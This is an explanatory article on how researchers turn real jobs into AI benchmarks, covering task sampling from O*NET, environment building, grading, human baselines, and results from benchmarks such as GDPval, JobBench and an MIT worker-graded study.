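# Testing language models on tasks taken from real jobs

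## What it means to turn a job into a test

A job-based benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that researchers derive from work people do or have done in their jobs. The system is usually a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text and code in response to written instructions. It receives an assignment, such as drafting a legal brief or fixing a software bug, along with the files it needs, and a grader scores the result. Many early benchmarks of this kind drew on programming, but since 2025 they have spread to accounting, law, nursing, video editing and dozens of other occupations.

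### Why evaluators turned from exams to work

Until recently, evaluators relied mostly on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. As in a written exam, the model only answers questions and doesn't act on anything. MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects, is a well-known example. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to mark, but leading models eventually score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks reach this point, called saturation, within years or even months of their introduction. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). The testing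 company Artificial Analysis now lists the original version of that exam under "legacy evaluations", along with MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Knowledge work carries a quarter of the total weight in the company's current index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, although a variant of Humanity's Last Exam still counts for a tenth.

OpenAI said it built GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products from 44 occupations, because rising exam scores left it unclear what a model could do in a job. Its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that academic tests and coding competitions often fall short of what many people handle in their everyday work. OpenAI also wanted to learn what models can do earlier than economic statistics would show it, since major technologies have taken more than a decade to go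 from invention to widespread adoption. The question remains open, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) puts "Can AI do my job?" first on its list. It notes that most benchmarking so far has covered narrowly scoped tasks such as fixing bugs and writing reports. In Epoch's polling, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task.

### Jobs, tasks and environments

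A job is a position with continuing duties, held by someone who has colleagues, habits and memories of earlier work. A task is one bounded piece of that work, and its deliverable is the finished product the worker hands over, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that the form of a task is a poor guide to the job it belongs to. For example, compiling a table of figures from a set of reports can be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and the two have different standards.

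An agent is a language model that takes many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, separates the model, which decides what to do, from the "harness", the software that supplies it with information and carries out the actions it proposes. The agent works in an environment, which consists of the files, software and simulated people that it can read and change during the test. Testers must be able to reset the environment to the same starting state, because otherwise the second model tested would start with the first one's work already done.

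Many researchers choose which occupations to cover using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They sometimes also use it to check how much of each occupation their test represents. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPval* that their tasks cover most of the work activities O*NET lists for the 44 occupations they chose.

### One clerk's invoices in seven steps

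O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, links more than 19,000 task statements, each a single line, to its occupations. On the page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, one line covers matching order forms with invoices, and another covers reconciling or reporting discrepancies in records. Someone who does both tasks might be like the following invented person.

Every Monday, a clerk at a furniture manufacturer compares each supplier invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note, then sends the finance manager a list of invoices to hold back from payment. This week, four of the 60 invoices do not match. One supplier billed the same order twice under different invoice numbers. Another delivered twelve table legs too few. A third charged more for hinges than the order states, but the purchasing manager had agreed to the increase by phone and mentioned it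 to the clerk in the corridor. The fourth invoice is off by forty cents. The clerk lists the duplicate invoice and the short delivery and lets the other two through.

Turning this Monday's work into a test takes seven steps: choosing which work to sample, observing or collecting it, saving the starting state, writing the specification, building the environment, deciding how to grade, and getting a human baseline.

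Researchers use quite different criteria to choose the work. OpenAI selected occupations by their share of wages in large industries. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) started from job categories that employ many people, and *JobBench* (2026) started from tasks that workers said they would like to delegate. Researchers then filter the tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) cut 18,796 task statements to 2,131, largely by keeping only tasks that a person can finish on a computer and performs more than monthly. The clerk's weekly invoice reconciliation at her computer would pass, but her walk to the warehouse to recount the table legs and her talent for calming a supplier who is waiting for money would drop out before any researcher had met her.

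The second step is task capture, which means recording a piece of work with enough context for someone else to attempt it. If a researcher interviews the clerk, she will probably say that she matches invoices to orders and flags any that don't fit. That is true but leaves out the hinges. A screen recording would show her passing the hinge invoice without opening any other record, but not why. Her finished list contains two invoices and omits the two she let through. A researcher using any of these methods would miss the conversation in the corridor unless somebody thought to ask about it.

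Next, the records must look as they did on Monday morning, before she began. By the time a researcher collects them, the ledger shows which invoices the company paid, and the supplier may have sent a credit note for the double bill, which gives away the answer. *DuMateBench* (2026), which derives its tasks from user sessions on a commercial agent platform, reconstructs the history of each session, writes the instruction around a cutoff in that history, and rebuilds the workspace to match. Web access makes a clean starting state harder to keep. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One of them calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is plausibly easier for a model that can look up what happened.

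The specification is the written instructions for what the model should produce. The clerk has never had any, so somebody must write down for the test which invoices to check, which record counts when two conflict, what the list should look like and who will read it. Somebody must also decide whether to include the clerk's rule of ignoring differences under five dollars, which appears in no company document. Without the rule, a careful model may flag the fourth invoice over forty cents and lose points, but including it means the model no longer has to find out how this office works. Benchmarks differ on whether to leave such gaps. For *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), experts removed underspecified workflows from the pool, whereas the selection criteria in *π-Bench* (2026) required the user's first message to leave something out, so that the agent would have to recover it from earlier decisions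 or from the workspace.

Building the environment means supplying the ledger, the documents and the people. No company is likely to let an experimental agent into its live accounts, and the invoices carry suppliers' names and bank details, so builders use substitutes. *OS-Omni* (2026) replaces external services and private data with controlled local files or a stand-in application that has the same interaction structure. Builders also decide how much irrelevant material to include. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval tasks come with only the necessary information, while APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks from the company Mercor, surrounds each task with duplicate files and unrelated projects. In the clerk's case, a folder containing only 60 invoices and one email about hinges would make the solution almost obvious.

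The purchasing manager's phone call is the hardest thing to supply. The builder can create a simulated colleague for the agent to message, as in *TheAgentCompany*, or turn the call into a note among the files. The builder can also leave the call out, but that changes the correct answer, because a clerk who didn't know about the agreement should hold the hinge invoice. An experiment in *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) shows how much such decisions matter. Two industry experts independently built environments for the same tasks at a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. Switching from one expert's version to the other's changed agents' pass rates by 6.6 percentage points on average.

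Grading can take several forms, from a program that compares the final state of the records with the correct one, as in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), to experts who compare two deliverables side by side. For the invoices, a key with two entries may not be enough, because a program could easily check that a list exists in the right format without checking what is on it. Hua and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a deliverable with wrong data could pass every test. One task required a script that uploads a file of user records. The researchers wrote a version that scrambled all the email addresses, and it passed all six tests. The clerk also knows that paying a bill twice costs the company money, while holding a valid invoice loses it some goodwill. A simple key leaves out this difference, so the two errors count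 the same unless the grader weights them.

The last step is the human baseline, which is what a qualified person produced on the same task and the time and cost it took. According to Brand and Burnham, experts completed the GDPval tasks in 7 hours on average. For APEX-Agents, experts attempted only a subsample and averaged 2 hours. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses the hours that freelancers reported, which averaged 29. These three averages are different kinds of figures. The clerk might finish her invoices in ninety minutes because she knows the suppliers, while an outside accountant with the same files might need most of a day. The accountant is the fairer comparison for a model that has also never seen the company, but the clerk's time is a better guide to what the company would save. The clerk's list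 also needs checking, since she may have missed something.

Many candidate tasks don't make it through all seven steps. *OS-Omni* includes a task only if its builders can set up a meaningful starting state and evaluate the final result, and the *DuMateBench* pipeline discards sessions with little tool or file activity. This filtering leaves only work that somebody could store and check.

### Where the tasks come from

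Benchmarks differ most in how researchers access the work. The table begins with the least direct source. Simulation comes last because a simulated workplace can draw on any of the other sources.

| Source of tasks | What the researcher has | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' accounts | Answers to interviews or questionnaires | "I match invoices to orders" |
| Experts' past work | A finished product and the expert's memory of making it | An old list of held invoices, with a new written request to go with it |
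| Paid job records | A client's brief, the delivered files and the price | A freelance bookkeeper's spreadsheet and fee |
| Recordings | Screen activity, logs and files from the work itself | Every record she opened on Monday, without her reasons |
| Researchers' own work | A task whose background the tester knows firsthand | The testing company's own invoices, with its finance staff as graders |
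| Simulation | An invented or reconstructed workplace | A made-up ledger and a simulated purchasing manager |

Most benchmarks described as "real work" are built from what workers remember or from finished products, and few from direct observation. The US Department of Labor's task lists, published in O*NET, also rely on recall. The department gathers data on about 200 occupations a year by surveying workers at a random sample of businesses, though O*NET's listed sources now also include job postings, analysts' ratings and machine learning. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* also began with a questionnaire, from which experts drew 154 scenarios. Annotators turned these into 388 tasks inside simulated workspaces. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer. They learned unfamiliar fields from YouTube tutorials and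 software documentation, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own working days.

Basing a test on finished work products brings it closer to the real job, but how close is disputed. OpenAI describes every GDPval task as based on real work products, but adds that some are "similarly constructed" rather than actual pieces of work. Brand and Burnham class the same tasks as "devised by experts" and consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic because freelancers had completed its projects for paying clients. Those freelancers received an average of $41 for an old work sample, which is arguably a weak incentive to reconstruct the circumstances of the job.

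Researchers who test models on their own work have less of the job to reconstruct. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher listed tasks from their own job, including replicating the web interface of an economic model with over forty parameters. A task counts as complete only if the researcher would want to use the result in practice. The grader knows what the work was for, but the evidence covers only one person's job.

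Observation is rare. One reason, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, is that companies seldom share complete workflows because these often involve sensitive data and proprietary tools. Platform logs such as those behind *DuMateBench* are one way around this, but they record what people gave to an AI agent, not what they did themselves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) comes closer to observing people's own work. It converted the computer activity of human workers and agents into structured workflows and compared the two on the same tasks. The agents overwhelmingly wrote programs, even for visual tasks like design, where people typically used the software's interface.

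## Asking workers what they do and how well models do it

Researchers need to know what work people do before they can turn it into test tasks. Most ask workers or use an existing list compiled by asking workers. Some also ask workers which duties they would like to hand over to an AI system, and whether a model's attempt at one of those duties is good enough to use.

### O*NET as a sampling frame

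A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample, such as a register of voters for an opinion poll. Work missing from the list cannot appear in the test. For job-based benchmarks, the list is usually O*NET. Version 29.3 covers 923 occupations, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), a study of workers and software developers. O*NET's documentation page *Task Statements* shows that each statement comes with a label marking the task as core or supplemental, the number of workers who provided information, the date of the last update and the source. Workers also report how often they do a task, from hourly to once a year or less, and rate its importance on a five-point scale. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which studies AI agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, weights tasks by their average importance rating when it combines their scores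 into one for the whole occupation. It dropped 846 statements that lacked a valid rating.

*Where can AI be used?* (2026) points out that occupational databases exist mainly to inform people who are looking for work or planning a career. For a school leaver, it is enough to read that bookkeepers match order forms with invoices, but someone building a benchmark also needs to know how much of the week that task takes. The frequency ratings don't show this, because a bookkeeper may spend five minutes filing receipts every day and two days closing the accounts once a month. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, converted the frequency answers for 12,495 tasks into shares of each occupation's work, but these are shares of working time only if all tasks in an occupation take equally long.

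Other O*NET answers describe only the occupation as a whole. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how far AI could affect each occupation, has language models score individual tasks and shows them survey results on topics such as repetitive activity and letter writing. The instructions have to state that these figures are averages for the occupation and don't measure the task being scored. The lists also go out of date. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, describe the data as infrequently updated and based on small survey samples.

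Researchers then narrow the list to tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and their filters keep very different numbers of tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* kept 2,131, whereas *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* kept 10,131 with a similar filter. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-4o, which they used for screening, sometimes excluded nurses and teachers. A study at MIT kept the 11,768 tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Both of these larger pools therefore depend partly on a language model's judgment of which work suits language models. Existing benchmarks cover much less work than these pools might suggest. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of the 923 occupations have a task with at least five test prompts.

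### What 132 interviews added

To find out how much the official lists leave out, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built new lists for six occupations from interviews in *TaskNet*. Nordqvist (2026) describes the procedure in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. The researchers interviewed 132 workers about their everyday work and obtained 2,726 task reports, or about 21 per person. Their system put the reports into a standard form and merged them into 202 task statements. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202 for the study, although this doesn't mean that the statements have entered the public database. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

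Of the statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*, the new lists matched 75% of O*NET's 118 entries for these occupations, which leaves about 30 official tasks without a match. Some of those may be obsolete, and others may be real duties that the workers, on average 22 per occupation, did not mention.

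To check coverage, the researchers held back some workers' reports while building the lists. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks in those reports and O*NET covered 79%. This test probably favors TaskNet, because the held-back reports come from the same kind of interview as its list, and its 202 statements allow more chances for a match than O*NET's 118. TaskNet did only slightly better on employers' job postings, which are a more independent check, matching 72.5% of the listed activities to O*NET's 70.2%. But employers may leave out of their postings the same everyday duties that are missing from O*NET.

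The longer lists raised some estimates of exposure, meaning how far AI might affect an occupation, and lowered others. An estimate can change with the list even if the work stays the same. Suppose the official list for the bookkeeping clerk has ten equally important tasks and a model could speed up six of them, so her exposure is 60%. If interviews add five tasks and a model could speed up only one, because the other four involve phoning suppliers or walking to the warehouse, her exposure falls to 47%. If all five are emails and summaries that a model could draft, it rises to 73%.

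Jobs are also changing while researchers try to list their tasks. EconoTimes reports that, according to Mercor, AI had created or reshaped five of the TaskNet tasks, including designing prompts in software engineering and reviewing AI-written legal material. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these become a regular part of how they use it. If these become regular duties, a job can grow while its title stays the same, and a benchmark that samples by job title would miss the new duties.

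### A finer list for one field

TaskNet adds tasks at roughly the level of detail that O*NET already uses. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that this level is too coarse for AI research. The closest official occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description, so a benchmark builder who samples this task would still have to decide which work to test.

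Epoch applied the same method, breaking a job into tasks, to this one field. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring experiments, keeping large computer clusters working and keeping the finished model available to users. Epoch split a task further whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. This rule is useful for benchmarks too, because a single score is hard to interpret when AI can do only part of a task.

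Each task has a rating for how much current AI systems automate it. On this scale, 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective. It compiled the list of tasks by reading the literature and brainstorming. It didn't survey researchers, so no group like TaskNet's 318 raters has confirmed that the tasks are relevant. Epoch also warns that future AI systems might do research in ways that don't resemble the human workflow. An AI system that can share its results directly with others may never need to write a memo, and then a perfect score on memo writing would be weak evidence that it can do research.

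### Letting workers choose the tasks

*JobBench* (May 2026) chooses which tasks to test using WORKBank, the survey behind *Future of Work with AI Agents*. In that survey, about 1,500 workers rated duties in their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted an AI agent to take them over. The survey's researchers also interviewed 52 AI experts about what the technology can do, as Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* explains. *JobBench* ranks occupations with an average rating above 3 by total wages and selects 35. Within these, it keeps duties that also scored above 3 and that the team could digitize and evaluate.

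The team took each task's topic from the workers' ratings but had to invent the specific assignment. For reporters, the duty most in demand was checking reference materials to obtain relevant facts. In the resulting task, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, finds where readings exceed the limits, identifies the communities at high risk and assembles material for publication. Annotators sketched such scenarios and expanded them with AI assistance. The benchmark has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set, with an average of 3.9 files per task. In the main set, about half of the files are real public records and the rest are synthetic.

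JobBench grades each deliverable against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no questions. The builders link these questions into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and the agent earns a chain's points only if it passes every question in it. For example, an agent that names the right communities after using the wrong safety limit gets no points for that chain. A task's score is the weight of the chains passed divided by the total weight. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, does the marking. Its scores stayed within 0.7 points of those from the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5, but this comparison doesn't show whether either model would agree with a professional.

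JobBench includes a task only if repeated attempts by several agents, taken together, passed more than 90% of its rubrics. This removes criteria that are wrong or impossible to satisfy. It also removes tasks with a large part that no current agent can do, so JobBench can't be used to identify work that is entirely beyond current agents. It measures how much of an achievable task an agent completes in a single attempt.

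At launch, every model scored below 50% on the main set. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% in the Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.7% in OpenAI's Codex. No model outside the Claude and GPT families exceeded 19%. These results are from May 2026 and cover models released that spring or earlier. Scores depend on the harness as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% in Claude Code and 30.6% in OpenClaw, another harness.

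*JobBench* offers its method as an alternative to benchmarks that select work by economic value, which it says tell "a replacement story". The strongest point in its favor is that selecting by wages can find the right occupation but the wrong part of the job. For reporters, GDPval asks the model to edit a story from a packet of sources that somebody has already assembled. Workers wanted help with the earlier stage of finding and checking the facts, and few people outside the occupation would know that this stage takes up the tedious hours.

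However, workers' preferences are a poor guide to how much of the economy's work a model could do. A duty can account for a large share of wages even if people enjoy it and want to keep it. Employers, rather than workers, also usually decide what to automate. A newspaper that buys a fact-checking agent might give its reporters more time for interviews or employ fewer reporters, and how a benchmark selected its tasks doesn't affect that choice. JobBench used both preferences and wages to select occupations. The team ranked occupations by total wages after applying the preference threshold, so a small occupation whose workers badly want help could easily be left out.

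The scores also don't show that the work people want to delegate is especially hard for AI. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on the main JobBench set, but the first figure is the share of comparisons in which its output won or tied against an expert's, while the second comes from all-or-nothing rubric chains. JobBench's easier set is a better comparison because it covers the same occupations and also draws on duties that workers want to delegate. Scores on that set are 26 to 31 points higher. The main set's difficulty seems to come more from the conflicting files, web searches and extra reasoning steps that its builders added than from who chose the topics.

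### Workers as graders

Workers can also judge the results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), conducted at MIT, is the largest study of this kind covered here. To gain breadth, it omits the files and tools that a benchmark like JobBench includes.

The researchers began with the 11,768 O*NET tasks mentioned above. GPT-5 wrote six concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it could not produce enough valid examples. Then 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. The researchers recruited graders through the survey platform Prolific, all of them US residents with at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each grader first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative of the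 task, then rated five answers without being told that AI had written them.

Graders rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior. The main results count 7 or more as a success. Graders also estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers discarded and recollected about 43% of the data because of failed attention checks, repetitive answers, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

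They published a first version in March 2026 and a revised one in July, when they had more than three times as many evaluations.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Success in the second quarter of 2024 | About 50% on tasks of 3 to 4 hours | About 60% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| Success on the same tasks in the third quarter of 2025 | About 65% | Above 70% |
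| Projection for most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The two versions quote success rates for different task lengths, which makes the change look larger than it is. In the July data, the estimated success rate in mid-2024 for a task of median length, a little under three hours, was 57%. The estimate for the older models therefore rose by less than ten points. Part of the increase in the projection comes from moving the target date back by a year.

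The title refers to two ways in which AI could take over work. If a model succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones, each improvement moves the boundary and automates a narrow band of tasks suddenly, like a crashing wave. If success depends only weakly on length, improvement lifts all tasks gradually, like a rising tide. To tell the two apart, the researchers fitted the equation

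log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task duration)

Here the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, α sets the overall level, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27. If a task has a 60% success rate, this means that a task ten times as long would have a rate of about 53%. The research organization METR earlier found a β of −1.08 on tasks from software engineering and research, which would lower the same 60% to 34%. On this evidence, Mertens and colleagues conclude that the tide better describes most office work.

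Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the large difference between the two studies. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The researchers think it more likely that the kind of work matters, since METR's tasks often have one correct result, which many of their own tasks lack.

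The format of the test may also matter. A task usually takes a person a week because they have to find information, wait for colleagues, open files and redo things. When GPT-5 condenses the task to 150 words with everything supplied, and the answer fits on two pages, much of that work is gone, but the grader may still report that the task would take a week. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work with files, software and repeated exchanges with other people. They argue that the word limit would, if anything, hurt the longer tasks and make the curve steeper, and 84% of answers stayed below 600 words. Their argument about the limit is fair, but it doesn't address the effect of condensing the assignments. The curve could be flat for self-contained writing tasks and still be steep for the jobs they came from.

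Legal work had the lowest success rate, just under 50%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69%. The filter had already removed most of what mechanics do with their hands, so the higher rate doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

A success rate of 7 out of 10 is not the same as reliability. When models were required to succeed 80% of the time, the estimated length of the tasks they could complete never exceeded about five minutes during the period studied. The researchers call their projection to 2030 an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the same pace, and they see reasons for a slowdown. The newest models in the data are from August 2025, so the study offers only a projection for models released since then.

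### Work that workers don't mention

All of these studies depend on what people notice about their own work. The bookkeeping clerk's five-dollar rule probably wouldn't come up in an interview, because she doesn't think of it as a task. Short interviews make such omissions more likely. Mercor's *Truck Driver*, a recruiting notice for what the company calls a more accurate version of O*NET, offers to pay drivers for a single survey or interview of up to 30 minutes. A driver could describe the route, the cargo and the paperwork in that time, but perhaps not how they decide that a load has shifted.

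Asking more people doesn't help if they all overlook the same thing. TaskNet's raters judged statements drawn from earlier interviews, and its coverage test compared one group's recollections with another's, so a habit that nobody mentioned would not lower either result. Researchers could instead show people a list and ask them to tick what they do, since recognizing a task is easier than recalling it. But even O*NET's detailed work activities, which are more general than its task statements, number roughly 2,000, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* notes that survey respondents can't feasibly pick from so many. The list would also contain only activities that somebody had already thought of.

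An occupation's task list also hides differences between the people in it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey to link the use of generative AI to detailed tasks. In most occupations and tasks where people use it, fewer than half of the workers do. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in use between tasks, but far from all. Two clerks with the same task list may have different software, suppliers and managers, and a benchmark built from the list will resemble one of their jobs more than the other.

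Finally, a list doesn't show how its tasks connect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, required data on the order in which workers do their tasks. O*NET doesn't record this, so the researchers had a GPT model generate a sequence for each occupation. The same study found that 93% of 872 occupations contain at least one task exposed to AI, but that figure doesn't show whether the exposed tasks follow one another or are scattered among tasks that only a person can do. The clerk's list has separate lines for matching invoices, reporting discrepancies and preparing payments, but the later steps depend on the first. If she misses the duplicate invoice on Monday, the finance manager gets an incomplete list and the company pays twice. A benchmark that tests each line separately, with correct inputs every time, would give a model credit for the second and third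 steps even if its mistake at the first would have spoiled them on the job.

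## Rebuilding tasks from experts' past work

Researchers can build a test task from something an experienced professional has already made. The professional writes down what the client or manager wanted, gathers the files needed for the work, and hands over the finished product. Researchers then have to invent much less than when a worker only describes a duty in an interview, which leaves them to make up the request, the files and the correct result. OpenAI built GDPval from past work in this way in 2025. Agents' Last Exam, which a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, released in June 2026, starts from similar material but uses code to grade the results.

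### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues named GDPval after gross domestic product and began by selecting the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The published list has only four for retail trade, so the total is 44. Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

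To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o label every O*NET task as digital or not. They weighted each task by its ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. For example, if an occupation has three digital tasks with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and one physical task with a weight of 0.9, digital tasks make up 70% of the total weight, so the occupation passes.

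This rule includes some occupations that few people would call desk jobs. OpenAI lists registered nurses, concierges, recreation workers and supervisors of police among the 44. GDPval tests only the part of these jobs that people do on a computer, so a nursing task might involve writing a care plan but not treating a patient. The list includes accountants and order clerks but not bookkeeping clerks.

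OpenAI then recruited people to supply the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants passed, and those who did averaged 14 years of experience.

Each expert supplied a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that answers it. One public task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, asks the model to act as the sound technician for a touring band. The band's managers need a one-page stage plan to send to each venue, with icons for the amplifiers and microphones and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request says that the drummer wants a monitor at about the ten o'clock position and that the bass player also plays the accordion. On a real tour, the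 technician would probably have learned these details from the musicians. GDPval includes them in the request, and in a separate experiment GPT-5 did worse when requests left out such context.

Every task then went through review. An OpenAI model flagged submissions that seemed to belong to another occupation, needed physical work or looked like they would take only five minutes, but the expert could override the flag. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Next, someone from the occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the author on revisions. Each task had at least three reviews, and the average was five. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all, which researchers use to compare models.

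The public tasks for the 44 occupations involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (14%). A broad activity such as gathering information is easy to cover because almost any request involves it. The specific tasks are closer to the work an employer would consider handing over.

### From 12.5% to parity

Graders from the same occupation as the task's author compared the model's deliverable with the author's without knowing which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

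In the launch results of September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Its deliverables won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The rate for OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025.

Part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 came from appearance. Graders preferred Claude's slides and page layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers prompted the model to turn its pages into images and check them before submitting. This removed the squares and, together with other changes to the prompt, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. A model could therefore win or lose a comparison for reasons that had little to do with professional knowledge.

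Scores rose quickly after the launch. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, and GPT-5.4 later won or tied 83.0% of comparisons. "Parity" can be misleading, because these scores count ties in the model's favor. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% would score 50%, even though graders preferred the human's work more often. But at 83% the model loses at most 17% of the time, so it is hard to argue that the experts are still clearly ahead on tasks of this kind.

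The most current standings, from Artificial Analysis, compare models' work with each other's and no longer with the experts'. Artificial Analysis gives the models OpenAI's tasks, along with access to a command line and the web, and converts the results of the comparisons into Elo ratings. In this system, borrowed from chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively level. By the usual Elo formula, the ten-point gap between first and third means the leader would win about 51% of the time.

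Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. By the rating formula, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model's deliverable about 82% of the time. Readers can't infer from this how often it would beat an accountant's deliverable. Ratings from different months aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it anchors the scale in September.

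A newer model can also score lower than an older one on these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, tied for first place in its overall index but scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. It may have been as capable as Sol but stopped sooner, before doing the sort of checking that improves a document.

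### What a 90-fold speed advantage is worth

At launch, OpenAI said that the best models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. It added that these figures left out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect of adding it. They imagined a professional who gives the task to the model, checks the result, and does the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

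model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

For the public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, and review took an average of 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the professional has to redo the work 61% of the time, which adds an average of 0.61 × 404, or about 246 minutes per task. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 is therefore 404 / 360, or about 1.12 times faster than having the professional do the task alone, and saves about 44 minutes per task.

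| Model | Win rate | Speed advantage before review | After one attempt, review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327-fold | 0.87-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186-fold | 1.02-fold |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161-fold | 1.08-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90-fold | 1.12-fold |

The fastest model in the table, GPT-4o, would have made the professional slower, because checking its work took nearly two hours and the professional usually had to do the job anyway. The win rate matters much more than the model's own speed. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the ratio would have risen only from 1.12 to about 1.14. With these review and human times, a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%, because below that the review takes longer than the redoing it avoids. Counting review and redoing also shrank GPT-5's cost advantage, from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

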